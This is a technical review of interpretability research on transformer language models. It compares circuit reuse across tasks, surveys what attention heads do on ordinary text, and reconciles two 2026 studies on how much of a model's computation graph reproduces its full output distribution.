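Neurons have the opposite drawback because they don't give a stable description of the task. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for a single example contains about 24,000 neurons, but the average task circuit contains only 2,242. The neuron circuits also contain no attention heads, which may be why ablating the one for indirect objects left accuracy unchanged. The manual circuit for that task relied on heads to choose the name.

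Li and Subramani also tried a unit that researchers often propose as a replacement for neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. These directions are called features. With about 16,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2B, they obtained these averages under EAP-IG:

| Unit in Gemma-2-2B | Reuse | Specificity gap, as a share of intact accuracy | Units in a task's circuit |
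|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% | 2,242 |
| Features | 17.3% | 28.3% | 226 |

Circuits built from features were a tenth of the size, about as specific and somewhat more consistent. But most of the gain in consistency came from addition, where reuse rose from 4 to 41 per cent. Component circuits in this model had a reuse of 91 to 100 per cent and a gap of −0.2 per cent. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks tested.

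A circuit of recurring features can miss features that a task depends on. In the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 features common to most examples left the model with perfect accuracy, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between examples.

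### When shared heads do the same job

Overlap between circuits may reflect real reuse of components rather than a fault in the method. A model that has learned to copy one item from a list could use the same heads for names, colours and answer letters. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for such a case in GPT-2 Medium. They first found a close counterpart of the indirect-object circuit in this larger model, then traced a circuit for questions about coloured objects. A typical prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

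The two circuits contained 32 distinct heads in total and shared 25, which gives the 78 per cent overlap (a Jaccard index) that the paper reports. MLP layers can't have inflated this figure, because Merullo and colleagues patched only heads and left the MLP layers running.

The shared heads also do similar jobs. In both tasks, duplicate-token and induction heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads copy an item from the list into the output. The tasks differ mainly in the heads that connect these steps. In the indirect-object task, inhibition heads make the movers attend less to the repeated name. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads pass information to the movers about which object the question refers to. Blocking those three heads from attending to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6 to 35 per cent, about chance for three colours.

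The inhibition heads are active in the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours and don't help. Merullo and colleagues forced the three inhibition heads and a negative mover head to attend only to the two wrong colours, which raised accuracy from 49.6 to 93.7 per cent. Forcing only the inhibition heads to do this raised it to 81.5 per cent. The mover heads then paid less attention to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit.

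This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the overlap is, because it shows that the connection from inhibition heads to mover heads works for colours as well as names. But the researchers had to supply the information about which colours were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 Medium normally relies on this connection to answer colour questions.

Less similar tasks shared fewer components. Merullo and colleagues found 18 components for the greater-than task, but only four were also in the colour circuit and three in the indirect-object circuit. A circuit for naming capital cities shared four of its 16 components with both of those circuits, all of them mover heads. Overlap also varied with model size. In GPT-2 XL, the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the output were entirely different for the colour and indirect-object tasks, though several heads acted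 as movers in both. A large model can apparently carry out the same step with different heads, in which case overlap underestimates how much two tasks have in common.

### Telling a shared algorithm from shared infrastructure

Li and Subramani object that overlap between the circuits of two similar tasks isn't enough to show a shared algorithm, because every other task might need the same components. Comparisons with unrelated tasks, such as greater-than, help rule this out. Transfer is a more direct test, in which the researcher runs the model on one task with only the other task's circuit intact. If the two tasks share an algorithm, that circuit should still work.

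Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, tried this on a 58-million-parameter model trained to perform ten operations on strings of symbols, including copying a string, reversing it, and swapping its first and last symbols. They found the circuits by training masks over individual activations inside the attention and MLP modules, not over whole heads.

Most pairs of circuits had an overlap index between 0.20 and 0.30. Large circuits can overlap this much by chance. The largest kept 39 per cent of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an index of 0.24. Higher overlap also did not reliably mean better transfer between tasks. The circuits for reversing, swapping and shifting overlapped more than most (0.36 to 0.42) but did worse than others at each other's tasks.

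The transfer score can be misleading if the tasks have similar answers. The copying circuit had a faithfulness of 0.64 on the swapping task, but swapping leaves the middle of the string unchanged, so copying gets most of it right. On the symbols where the two answers differ, the score fell to 0.01. The swapping circuit, however, could copy well. Mondorf and colleagues also found that most of the copying circuit lies inside the other circuits, which fits the idea that copying is a step in several operations.

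They then combined circuits. Neither the repeating nor the reversing circuit could perform "echo", which outputs the string with its last symbol doubled, but the two together did so with 78 per cent accuracy. Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. However, the reversing circuit was up to 96 per cent accurate at reversing on its own, but only 45 per cent accurate when combined with the swapping circuit.

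Transfer can also reveal similarities that a count of shared edges misses. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared five tasks about the form of language, such as subject–verb agreement, with five that require other abilities, such as knowing capital cities. They tested five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Each circuit was the smallest set of highest-scoring edges that reached at least 85 per cent faithfulness.

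The median index between tasks was only 0.11. It was slightly higher among the tasks about form, at 0.15, which is weak evidence that they share a mechanism. But circuits for the form tasks transferred better to other form tasks than to the remaining five tasks, and circuits for those five also transferred better within their own group.

The figure of 0.11 is for shared edges and Li and Subramani's 0.56 is for shared components, so the two are compatible. Two circuits can contain the same heads and MLP layers but connect them differently. The edge circuits were also a smaller share of the graph, averaging between 0.7 and 3 per cent. Two random circuits that each had 2 per cent of the edges would have an index of about 0.01, and two that each had 10 per cent of the components would have one of about 0.05. Both results are roughly ten times what chance would give.

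Circuits may not be independent even when transfer between them fails. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found little overlap or transfer between arithmetic and grammar tasks, but some pairs of tasks transferred better than their overlap would suggest. Kisako and colleagues think that a few edges with large effects may serve several tasks, and a simple count of shared edges weights these the same as any other.

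Another approach is to compare what a shared head writes to the residual stream on each task. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that a head used by several tasks often produces a different output for each. When only the style of prompt changed, 73 per cent of the heads that represent the task were the same, and they produced the same outputs. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) counts a head as part of a shared circuit only if it ranks near the top on two tasks with no content in common and the vectors it writes on both point in similar directions.

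The form of the answer can also create overlap. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reports that a symbolic task and its natural-language version partly reuse the same heads. Since both tasks require a yes or no, the shared heads might only carry out the last step of producing the answer. The same concern applies to Li and Subramani's three multiple-choice tasks, one on colours and two on science. Under RelP, the circuits for these tasks had an index of 0.46 to 0.86.

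### When the wording changes

All these comparisons assume that each task has one circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests this by rewriting four tasks, including indirect objects and addition, in 32 versions. The versions differ in wording, complexity or subject matter, but the rule for finding the answer stays the same. An indirect-object prompt might have three people instead of two, a passive sentence instead of an active one, or letters instead of names.

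Across three models, the researchers compared 136 pairs of versions. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. They counted any drop in faithfulness larger than the noise in their measurements as a failure, so some failures may be small, but others were large. In one task, the prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, and the model must name the object in a given box. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

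One-way transfer can simply mean that one version includes the steps of the other. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, a circuit for adding three numbers also worked for adding two, but a circuit for adding two didn't work for adding three. The seven pairs with no transfer are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Their median edge overlap was 0.45, not much lower than the 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so overlap was again a poor indicator of whether the circuits were interchangeable.

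Not every change of wording has this effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* describes an earlier experiment by Nainani and colleagues in which the indirect-object circuit persisted when the prompt changed, but gained some input edges. Kisako and colleagues found that the circuits for calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" were relatively similar to each other, and less similar to the circuit for spelling out the same expression without calculating it. In that experiment, the circuit depended more on the task than on how the prompt was written.

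A circuit can be faithful on a whole dataset and still combine several mechanisms, which its faithfulness score does not reveal. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* mixed addition problems with the questions about boxes and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. With 5 per cent of the edges, the circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. Circuits found on one task alone failed on the other, scoring 0.12 and −0.17. The mixed circuit was mostly the two single-task circuits put together. Of its edges, 28 per cent were in both, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the box circuit and 2 per cent in neither.

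The researchers propose grouping the examples by their edge scores before searching for circuits. This grouping separated different tasks cleanly, and it put the two versions largely into different groups in all seven pairs with no transfer. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

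## What does one attention head do across ordinary text?

Researchers usually name a head after what it does on one task. The "name movers" in GPT-2 small, for example, got their label from prompts built on fifteen sentence templates, which cover very little of the text a language model processes. On other text, one of these heads may do the same job, a broader one, or several that have nothing to do with names.

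### A survey of all 144 heads

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to examine every head in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds each activation from a few learned features. Many of these features respond to a pattern people can recognise, such as text inside a question.

They trained one autoencoder per layer. Its input was the averaged values from all twelve heads, placed end to end before the output matrix, so each feature is a list of 768 numbers in which every head has its own block of 64. If dₖ is the block for head k, the head's share of the feature is

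share of head k = ‖dₖ‖ / (‖d₁‖ + … + ‖d₁₂‖)

Suppose one head's block has length 0.9 and the other eleven have length 0.13 each. The head's share is 0.9 / 2.33, or 39 per cent, compared with 8 per cent if all the blocks were equally long.

For each head, Krzyzanowski took the ten features in which it had the largest share. He read the passages that activated each feature most, and checked which earlier tokens the feature drew on and which next tokens it made more likely. He counted a head as a candidate for having a single job only if all ten features were closely related. Fourteen heads met this test, and the other 130, or 90 per cent, seemed to do at least two different things.

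Head 8.1 looked single-purpose because all ten of its features copy a preposition from earlier in the text. Two heads from the indirect-object circuit had the same roles on ordinary text as in the circuit. All the top features of 6.9 were induction features, and those of 4.11 fitted a previous-token head. Some other heads from that circuit had no features related to their circuit role among their top ten, perhaps because that role isn't their main function.

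The autoencoder features for head 10.2 suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and predicts the characters at the end of web addresses. To test this without the autoencoder, the team wrote prompts for each task and ablated every head in layer 10 in turn. Ablating 10.2 did the most damage on both sets of prompts. Wang and colleagues had already listed this head as a backup name mover, so it has at least three known roles.

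The figure of 90 per cent is a rough estimate that could be too high or too low. Ten features are a small sample, so a head with a less prominent second job could pass as single-purpose. But an autoencoder can also split one general job into many features. In a small two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features, each for a different next token, which a reader groups together only because induction is already familiar. All ten features of head 5.10 track what the text is about. The survey counted this head as having several jobs because some of the topics are unrelated, though tracking the topic could also be a single job.

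The autoencoders also miss some of what the heads write. When the researchers replaced a layer's attention outputs with the autoencoder's version, the model kept between 76 and 99 per cent of the improvement those outputs make to its predictions. The features describe only what a head writes, not what determines where it attends. Because the researchers picked the features most concentrated in one head for their survey, they were likely to overlook work that several heads do together.

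### What a narrow set of prompts can hide

The same researchers found that two heads with the same label can behave differently. Heads 5.1 and 5.5 are both induction heads, so they attend to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. When only the current token matches, 5.5 puts about 70 per cent of its attention on that following token, and 5.1 puts less than 30 per cent there. When at least two tokens in a row match, 5.1 also puts more than 70 per cent there. The researchers took real passages with matches of two or more tokens and changed a word so that only one token still matched. Attention to the following token fell from 55 to 5 per cent in 5.1 but stayed at 43 per cent in 5.5. A test that repeats a long block of random tokens would miss this difference, because nearly every match in it is at least two tokens long.

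Templates can also mislead researchers about the information that a head passes on. Wang and colleagues had concluded that the induction heads in the indirect-object circuit supply the position of the first "John". The autoencoder features suggested that the heads more specifically supply whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and". To test this, Kissane and colleagues patched the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered prompts. When they changed the names and added text at the start and between the two mentions, but kept the name on the same side of "and", the patch preserved 93 per cent of the logit difference, measured against setting those outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it preserved 43 per cent.

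Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic built *HeadVis*, a tool for studying attention heads that starts from ordinary text instead of a task. It shows where a head attends across a large dataset, and which features at the attending and attended-to tokens make it attend there. They used it on Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's older commercial models.

One of the model's early heads was known to help work out how long a line of text is by attending from one line break to the previous one. On the full dataset, it also attended from later to earlier pieces of numbers and long words. For example, the tokenizer splits the year 1776 into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". In "interpretability", it attends from "ability" to "interpret". These three behaviours covered most of the examples the researchers looked at. The head's queries, keys and outputs also formed three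 separate clusters, which suggests that the head itself treats the cases differently.

Even a behaviour that looks obvious may have hidden limits. When Luger and colleagues varied the year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit they had seen no sign of in the examples. They haven't yet done the most direct test of polysemanticity, which would be to replace the head with three simpler ones and check whether these together reproduce its output.

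For another head, the full dataset suggested one broad job instead of several. Earlier work had named it for selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the passages that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It was also active when the model was about to label the sentiment of a text or name the next speaker in a dialogue. In each case, it attended to content that earlier layers had marked as relevant and copied it. Its activations formed one continuous cloud. A single job is Luger and colleagues' best guess, but they have checked only a handful of examples closely and can't yet describe the job precisely enough to test that description on the rest.

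Both surveys depend on people reading examples. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, propose a numerical baseline. They average a head's attention from each type of token to every other type over a large corpus, and use this average to predict the head's output. The gap between the predicted and actual output measures how much the head responds to the particular passage. Early in the training of three Pythia models, they could replace every head with its average without making the models' predictions worse. This stopped working at about the time induction appeared. In a trained model, the known induction heads are among those with the largest gaps. The measure doesn't show how many jobs a head has, but it finds heads whose average behaviour is a poor guide to what they do in a given passage.

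### One job spread over several heads

A head can also look meaningless because it does only part of a job. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out a case where this has to happen. They trained small transformers on sequences from a process with three hidden states. At each step the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and emits one of three tokens that hints at its state. To predict the next token, the model has to estimate the current state from the tokens so far. In the attention layer, a token n steps back should affect this estimate in proportion to

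(1 − 3x)ⁿ

For x = 0.15, the weights for the last three steps are 0.55, 0.30 and 0.17, and a single head can learn them as its attention pattern. For x = 0.45, the process nearly always changes state, so a hint of state 1 one step ago is evidence against state 1 now, and the weights become −0.35, 0.12 and −0.04. One head can't produce these alternating signs, because attention weights can't be negative and writing the opposite vector would reverse the sign at every distance. It takes two heads, one for the even distances and another that writes the opposite vector for the odd distances. With only one head, the transformers learned an incomplete version and predicted worse.

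*When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* (2026) extends this to several independent hidden processes, or factors, in the same sequence. Unlike in ordinary language, the correct update for each factor is known in advance. According to *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), transformers trained on such data keep their estimates of the factors in orthogonal parts of the residual stream. They don't have to use a separate head for each factor, because the correct update determines only the sum of what all the heads write.

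To see how much freedom this leaves, suppose factor A fades by a factor of 0.6 per step and factor B by 0.3.

| | One step back | Two steps back |
|---|---|---|
| Weight needed for A | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Weight needed for B | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Attention of head 1 | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Attention of head 2 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

In the table, head 1 attends according to the average of the two factors' patterns, which is right for neither factor. The update is still correct if head 1 writes A with strength 2, and head 2 writes A with strength −1 and B with strength 1. For A, this gives 2 × 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.6 one step back and 2 × 0.225 − 0.09 = 0.36 two steps back. A is then spread over two heads and head 2 works on both factors, although the two heads could instead take one factor each.

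Ablation would give a confusing picture of these heads. Setting head 2 to zero raises the weight on A from 0.6 to 0.9 and removes B, so head 2 would appear as a negative head in a circuit for A and as the only head in a circuit for B. The paper instead introduces effective subspace attention, which combines a head's attention with what it writes into one factor's part of the stream. In the example, summing this over both heads gives exactly the 0.6 and 0.36 required for A, even though neither head's attention pattern explains A on its own.

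The arrangement of heads varied across the trained transformers. Some heads specialised in one factor, some jointly handled a single factor, and some contributed to several. The arrangement depended on how quickly the factors fade, how many heads there were and how training went.

Nobody has shown that a real language model has behaviours that make sense only when one looks at several heads together. Luger and colleagues suspect that such behaviours exist but say they have no confirmed example. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) provides some indirect evidence. It reports that when its method splits a layer's query and key matrices into simpler parts, most parts span several heads.

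### Several jobs within one head's weights

A head can do unrelated jobs because its matrices have room for them. In GPT-2 small, the value and output matrices together turn a 768-number stream vector into another 768-number vector, but everything passes through only 64 numbers on the way. Singular value decomposition, a standard operation in linear algebra, rewrites their product as a sum of at most 64 simple terms:

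V O = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₆₄ u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Each term measures how far the stream points along a direction u, multiplies that by σ, and writes the result along a direction v. The u directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the v directions. One term could copy names and another could copy digits. At a token where the stream contains a digit and no name, only the second would write anything.

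The query and key matrices split in the same way, so one term can match names to positions that need a name, and another can do the same for digits. The head still has only one set of attention weights, which add up to 1, so the two jobs compete if both apply at once. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) describes a head on this basis as a set of gated channels. Information passes between two tokens only if they activate a matching pair of query and key directions and the source token also activates a value direction.

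An MLP neuron writes along a single direction, so if it has two meanings, later components can only distinguish them using other neurons. Luger and colleagues point out that an attention head doesn't have this problem, since it can write the result of each job along a different direction.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, looked for these directions in GPT-2 small. They split every head and MLP layer into singular directions and trained a mask to keep as few as possible while matching the model's output. On the indirect-object task, about 9 per cent of the directions were enough to keep accuracy at 70 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for the full model. They then examined the directions with high mask values in head 9.6, one of the name movers:

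- Direction 1 responds to the first token of the text 20 to 25 times as strongly as to later tokens.
- Direction 7 separates names from actions. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", it gives "Jerry" 2.87 and "Mary" 2.78, but "went" −4.33 and "gave" −4.17.
- Direction 28 responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. In one prompt, "Kevin" gets 5.22 the first time and 2.07 the second.

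These look more like steps in one job than separate jobs, since finding names and telling them apart from verbs both help to copy a name. This is to be expected, because the researchers chose the directions using prompts from a single task. The example shows that a head's weights contain distinct parts, but not that head 9.6 does anything unrelated to names.

Ahmad, Joshi and Modi acknowledge that they have no formal argument that singular directions correspond to real steps in the computation. The decomposition always produces directions at right angles to each other, whether or not the head's functions divide that way. The masks also worked less well on the greater-than task, with an exact-match score of 0.33, than on the indirect-object task, with 0.77.

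### What an edge between two heads carries

An edge in the head-level graph means only that one component's output affects another. If head A can write along many directions and head B can read along many, the edge from A to B can carry different messages on different inputs. Suppose that A writes "the name came before 'and'" on one prompt and "this is a digit" on another, and each message raises B's attention to some token by the same amount. Patching the edge then has the same effect on B's attention in both cases, and the graph shows the same edge. Giving B separate query, key and value inputs doesn't distinguish the messages if both enter through the query.

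Luger and colleagues traced one message of this kind in Claude Haiku 3.5, using a passage about a trip to Zambia. One head attended from the word "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and wrote features for Zambia at "a". A later head, in the middle layers, attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to that "a", even though it was in an unrelated phrase. The later head was responding to the mismatch between the two countries. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", its attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. An edge between the two heads would show that the first affects the second, but not that the message was about Zambia.

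*Talking Heads* (2024) finds that some pairs of heads communicate along a single direction. In the indirect-object task, changing the strength of one such signal from an inhibition head was enough to make a mover head attend to the other name. The inhibition signals are also active on ordinary text, not just on sentences with two names.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) label each edge with the signal it carries. Their method, ACC++, starts from a head that attends from one token to another. It splits the attention score into contributions, one for each pair of an earlier component and a singular direction of the head's query–key matrix. It then removes the largest contributions until the attention falls below a threshold. Each removed contribution becomes an edge labelled with its direction, and the method repeats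 the process on the earlier heads it finds.

For indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small, this gives an average of 154 edges per prompt. A language model then describes each signal after reading passages where it is strong. The description fitted such passages better than random ones, by a statistically significant margin, for 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small but only 31 per cent in the larger Gemma-2-2B. ACC++ explains where heads attend but not what they copy from there, so the descriptions cover only part of the information that passes between heads.

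With the edges labelled, Franco and colleagues could see differences that a list of components does not show. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for a prompt depended strongly on which of the two names came first, and the same heads received systematically different signals in the different groups of prompts. When they ran the task in four languages, the circuits reused many of the same components, but the signals were often specific to one language. An overlap index based on components would count these circuits as similar, even where the heads pass different information to each other.

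## How much of the graph is needed to reproduce a model's full output?

The circuits described so far each cover one task, such as choosing between two names. A model's full output assigns a probability to every possible next token, about 50,000 of them in GPT-2 small. Even on a single task, requiring a circuit to match all these probabilities makes it larger. Researchers can apply the same requirement to ordinary text, where no template limits what the next word depends on. One group did this twice in 2026 and seemed to get opposite answers.

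### Measuring the whole distribution

Both studies compare the subgraph's output with the full model's by total variation distance. If the full model gives token w the probability p(w) and the subgraph gives it q(w), then

TV = ½ Σ |p(w) − q(w)|, summed over the vocabulary

This is the amount of probability one would have to move between tokens to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 when the two are identical and 1 when they have no likely token in common. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, and the model is continuing "The keys on the cabinet":

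| Next word | Full model | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|---|
| are | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| were | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| is | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| TV from the full model | 0 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Subgraph A has the right top answer but gives it much too high a probability, and its distance is ½ (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.05) = 0.30. Subgraph B makes "are" six times as likely as "is", as the full model does. It would therefore get a perfect faithfulness score on the logit difference between those words, even though its top answer is "were".

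Unlike total variation distance, KL divergence can depend heavily on rare words. If the full model gives a word a probability of 0.001 and the subgraph's probability for it shrinks towards zero, the KL divergence grows without limit, while the total variation distance changes by at most 0.001.

The group also reports a measure that is easier to picture, the largest "nucleus" that a subgraph recovers. A nucleus is the set of most likely tokens that together hold a given share of the probability. Recovering the top 20 per cent can mean getting a single token right. In the table, that nucleus contains only "are", while the top 80 per cent also includes "were".

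### The February study: no small subgraph is enough

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, February 2026) reports tests of 13 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters on 5,000 fragments of Wikipedia text, averaging 20 words each. The tests used the token-by-token graph described earlier, in which heads are edges between residual stream states. Each MLP layer has one edge per position, and further edges carry the existing stream past each head and MLP layer unchanged.

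Patching every edge of such a graph would take far too long, so they adapted a method from *Information Flow Routes* (2024), which traces important edges back from the output after a single run of the model:

1. Start from the final state at the last position, which determines the prediction.
2. Measure the vector that each incoming edge adds to this state, by summing the absolute values of its numbers. Keep the edge if the sum is at least τ.
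3. Do the same for every state that a kept edge comes from, using the same τ throughout the model.
4. Set all other edges to zero, run the model again and compute the total variation distance.

They repeated this at 15 values of τ, from 1 down to 0.0000001, to get subgraphs ranging from a few edges to nearly the whole graph.

In all 13 models, the error fell roughly in a straight line as the subgraph grew. If a small part of the graph produced most of the output, the error would have dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. At one setting, the subgraphs for OLMo2-7B contained 30 per cent of the edges on average, yet recovered at most about the top 20 per cent of the probability, which was enough to give the most likely token but little else. Smaller subgraphs often kept the top token and flattened the rest of the distribution.

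To summarise the whole curve in one number, Kervadec and colleagues define computation density as the area under the error when one plots it against the subgraph's share of the edges:

density = ∫₀¹ error(s) ds

An error that falls in a straight line from 1 to 0 gives a density of 0.5. If the error instead fell to 0.4 once the subgraph had 1 per cent of the edges, and then declined steadily to 0, the density would be about 0.2. The measured densities clustered around the middle of the scale. The group concluded that computation in language models is generally dense, and that this casts doubt on the search for sparse circuits.

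### The May study: a small core and a long refinement

The same group published a follow-up in May 2026 on ten models of 7 to 15 billion parameters. They normalised the scores at each receiving node, so an edge's score reflects its share of what that node receives. They also replaced the threshold with a best-first search, which repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge that leads into the current subgraph until it reaches a chosen number of edges.

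The error now fell in two phases. In what the group calls the construction phase, from 0.01 to 1 per cent of the graph, every added edge improved the match considerably. About 0.1 per cent of the edges recovered the most likely token, and 1 per cent recovered the top 40 to 60 per cent of the probability. In the refinement phase, each further edge improved the match only slightly, so a closer match required a subgraph many times larger.

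The percentages are easier to judge as numbers of edges. The count that gave about five million edges for 100 tokens gives 325,528 for a 25-token prompt, in a model with 32 layers of 32 heads:

| Share of the graph | Edges | What the subgraph recovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 33 | Almost nothing; the construction phase starts |
| 0.1% | 326 | The most likely token |
| 1% | 3,255 | The top 40 to 60 per cent of the probability |
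| 100% | 325,528 | The full distribution |

The group puts the end of the refinement phase at 100 per cent of the graph, so they do not consider the output complete at any smaller size. Still, 1 per cent may be enough for passable text, because many text generators sample only from the top part of the distribution. The group gives the top 60 per cent as a typical setting for good quality. But 3,255 edges for one next-token prediction are already far more than anyone could interpret one by one.

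The shape of the graph partly explains the start of the construction phase. A route through the graph takes two steps per layer, one past the attention heads and one past the MLP layer, so the shortest route from a prompt token to the output of a 32-layer model has 64 edges. A subgraph of 33 edges therefore can't connect any token to the output. This fits the group's observation that subgraphs below 0.01 per cent consisted almost entirely of edges from the last layers.

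As the subgraphs grew beyond that, the share of edges from early layers rose sharply. In Qwen3-14B-Base, this share peaked when the subgraph contained about 0.1 per cent of the full graph, with about 80 per cent of its edges coming from the first half of the model. The share from later layers then grew. Another study, *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), supports this division between early and later layers. It describes early layers as predicting frequent words before much of the context is available, and later layers as revising most of these predictions to fit the text.

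Attention edges also make up a much smaller share of the small core than of the full graph. They account for over 99 per cent of the graph's edges, because a head has a separate edge for every pair of positions. In the core of Qwen3-14B-Base, only about half the edges were attention edges, while about 20 per cent came from MLP layers and 30 per cent carried the stream forward unchanged. If the same proportions held for the 25-token example, the core would contain 163 of 323,200 attention edges, or about one in 2,000, and 65 of 776 MLP edges, or about one in 12. The share of attention edges then rose during refinement.

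### Why the conclusions differ

Both studies included OLMo2-7B. In the February study, 30 per cent of the model's graph recovered little more than the top token. In the May study, subgraphs about 300 times smaller did the same. The model hadn't changed, so most of the edges in the February subgraph can't have been necessary for that token.

A likely reason is that February's method used the same threshold τ everywhere. Vectors tend to be larger in later layers, because the residual stream accumulates everything written before, but layer normalisation makes a vector's size relative to the rest of the stream matter more than its absolute size. Suppose a state in an early layer receives three vectors of sizes 6, 3 and 1, and a state in a late layer receives vectors of sizes 300, 60 and 40. A threshold of 20 keeps all three late edges and drops all the early ones, although the vector of size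 6 makes up 60 per cent of what its state receives. To keep the edge for that vector, τ has to fall to 6, which also keeps every late edge whose vector is at least that size.

With normalised scores, the early edge counts as 60 per cent and the late ones as 75, 15 and 10 per cent. The search then takes the early edge before the two smaller late ones, if it has reached both states. That would explain why the May subgraphs could be much smaller and still include the early layers. But the group changed the scores, the search and the selection of models together, so we can't tell from the two sets of results how much each change contributed.

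The choice of axis also affects whether the small core is visible. On a linear axis from 0 to 100 per cent, the entire construction phase falls within the first 1 per cent. The May study tested 26 sizes, 17 of them at or below 1 per cent, and compared them on a logarithmic scale, which gives the two phases equal width. But the choice of axis can't be the whole explanation, since it wouldn't change how much OLMo2-7B recovers with 30 per cent of its edges.

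The February claim that computation is dense therefore doesn't hold for the most likely token. For the full distribution, the two studies agree more than they seem to, because in both the error keeps falling as the subgraph grows towards the full graph. Similarly, even for the single task of identifying indirect objects, head-level circuits in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) had to become much larger to get from 85 or 90 per cent faithfulness to nearly 100.

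### Why some predictions need more edges

Both studies found that the share of the graph needed varies widely between inputs. For some fragments in the February study, a small subgraph of OLMo2-7B matched the full distribution almost perfectly. For another, which ended "dates back to the 17th century. Then", the density was 0.8, so the error stayed high until almost the whole graph was included. Many different words could follow "Then", and the subgraph has to reproduce all their probabilities.

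Density was also higher, on average, when the model was less certain of the next token, though the relationship was weak (a mean correlation of 0.22 across the models in the May study). Some of this relationship may come from the way closeness to the full model is measured. If the full model gives one word a probability of 0.98, any subgraph that gives this word at least 0.98 is within 0.02 of the full model, whatever it does with the rest of the vocabulary. When the probability is spread over hundreds of words, a subgraph has to match many more probabilities to get that close. So a high density on such inputs doesn't necessarily mean that the model does more work to process them.

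The variation is partly shared across models. When Kervadec and colleagues ranked the fragments by density, the mean correlation between pairs of models was 0.48. In the May study it was 0.52, with a range from 0.26 to 0.71. Properties of the text must therefore account for some of the variation, though models trained on similar data may also share tendencies that have little to do with how hard a text is.

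Word frequency is one such property. In the February study, the group had five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters continue 660 prompts by 30 tokens each, then fitted a statistical model that predicted density from a word's frequency and position. Density was higher for rare words in every model. It also fell as the text got longer in three models, but changed little in the other two. The May study likewise found that predictions of frequent tokens needed fewer edges, with correlations between −0.22 and −0.45. The group takes this to suggest that a small subgraph is enough for shallow statistics, such as how common a word is in general. If so, the small core may often give the right top token without much of the processing that people most want to explain.

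### What the percentages do and don't bound

A subgraph that works sets an upper bound on the size of the smallest sufficient subgraph. If a subgraph fails, another of the same size might succeed. The drop from 30 to 0.1 per cent shows how loose such a bound can be, and a better search might shorten the refinement phase too. Both searches rate an edge by the vector it carries, not by its effect on the output. They could therefore include two large vectors that cancel out and miss a small one that a later head depends on.

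The group compared its May search, which picks edges by score, with one that takes MLP edges and unchanged-stream edges first and then picks the rest at random. The May search gave a better match at every size, so the scores are informative, but this doesn't show that its subgraphs are close to the smallest possible. The group also removed the subgraph's attention and MLP edges from the full graph. Removing fewer than 0.01 per cent of all edges did little harm, but removing more soon caused very large errors. The selected edges therefore matter to the intact model, although other edges might be able to replace them in a subgraph.

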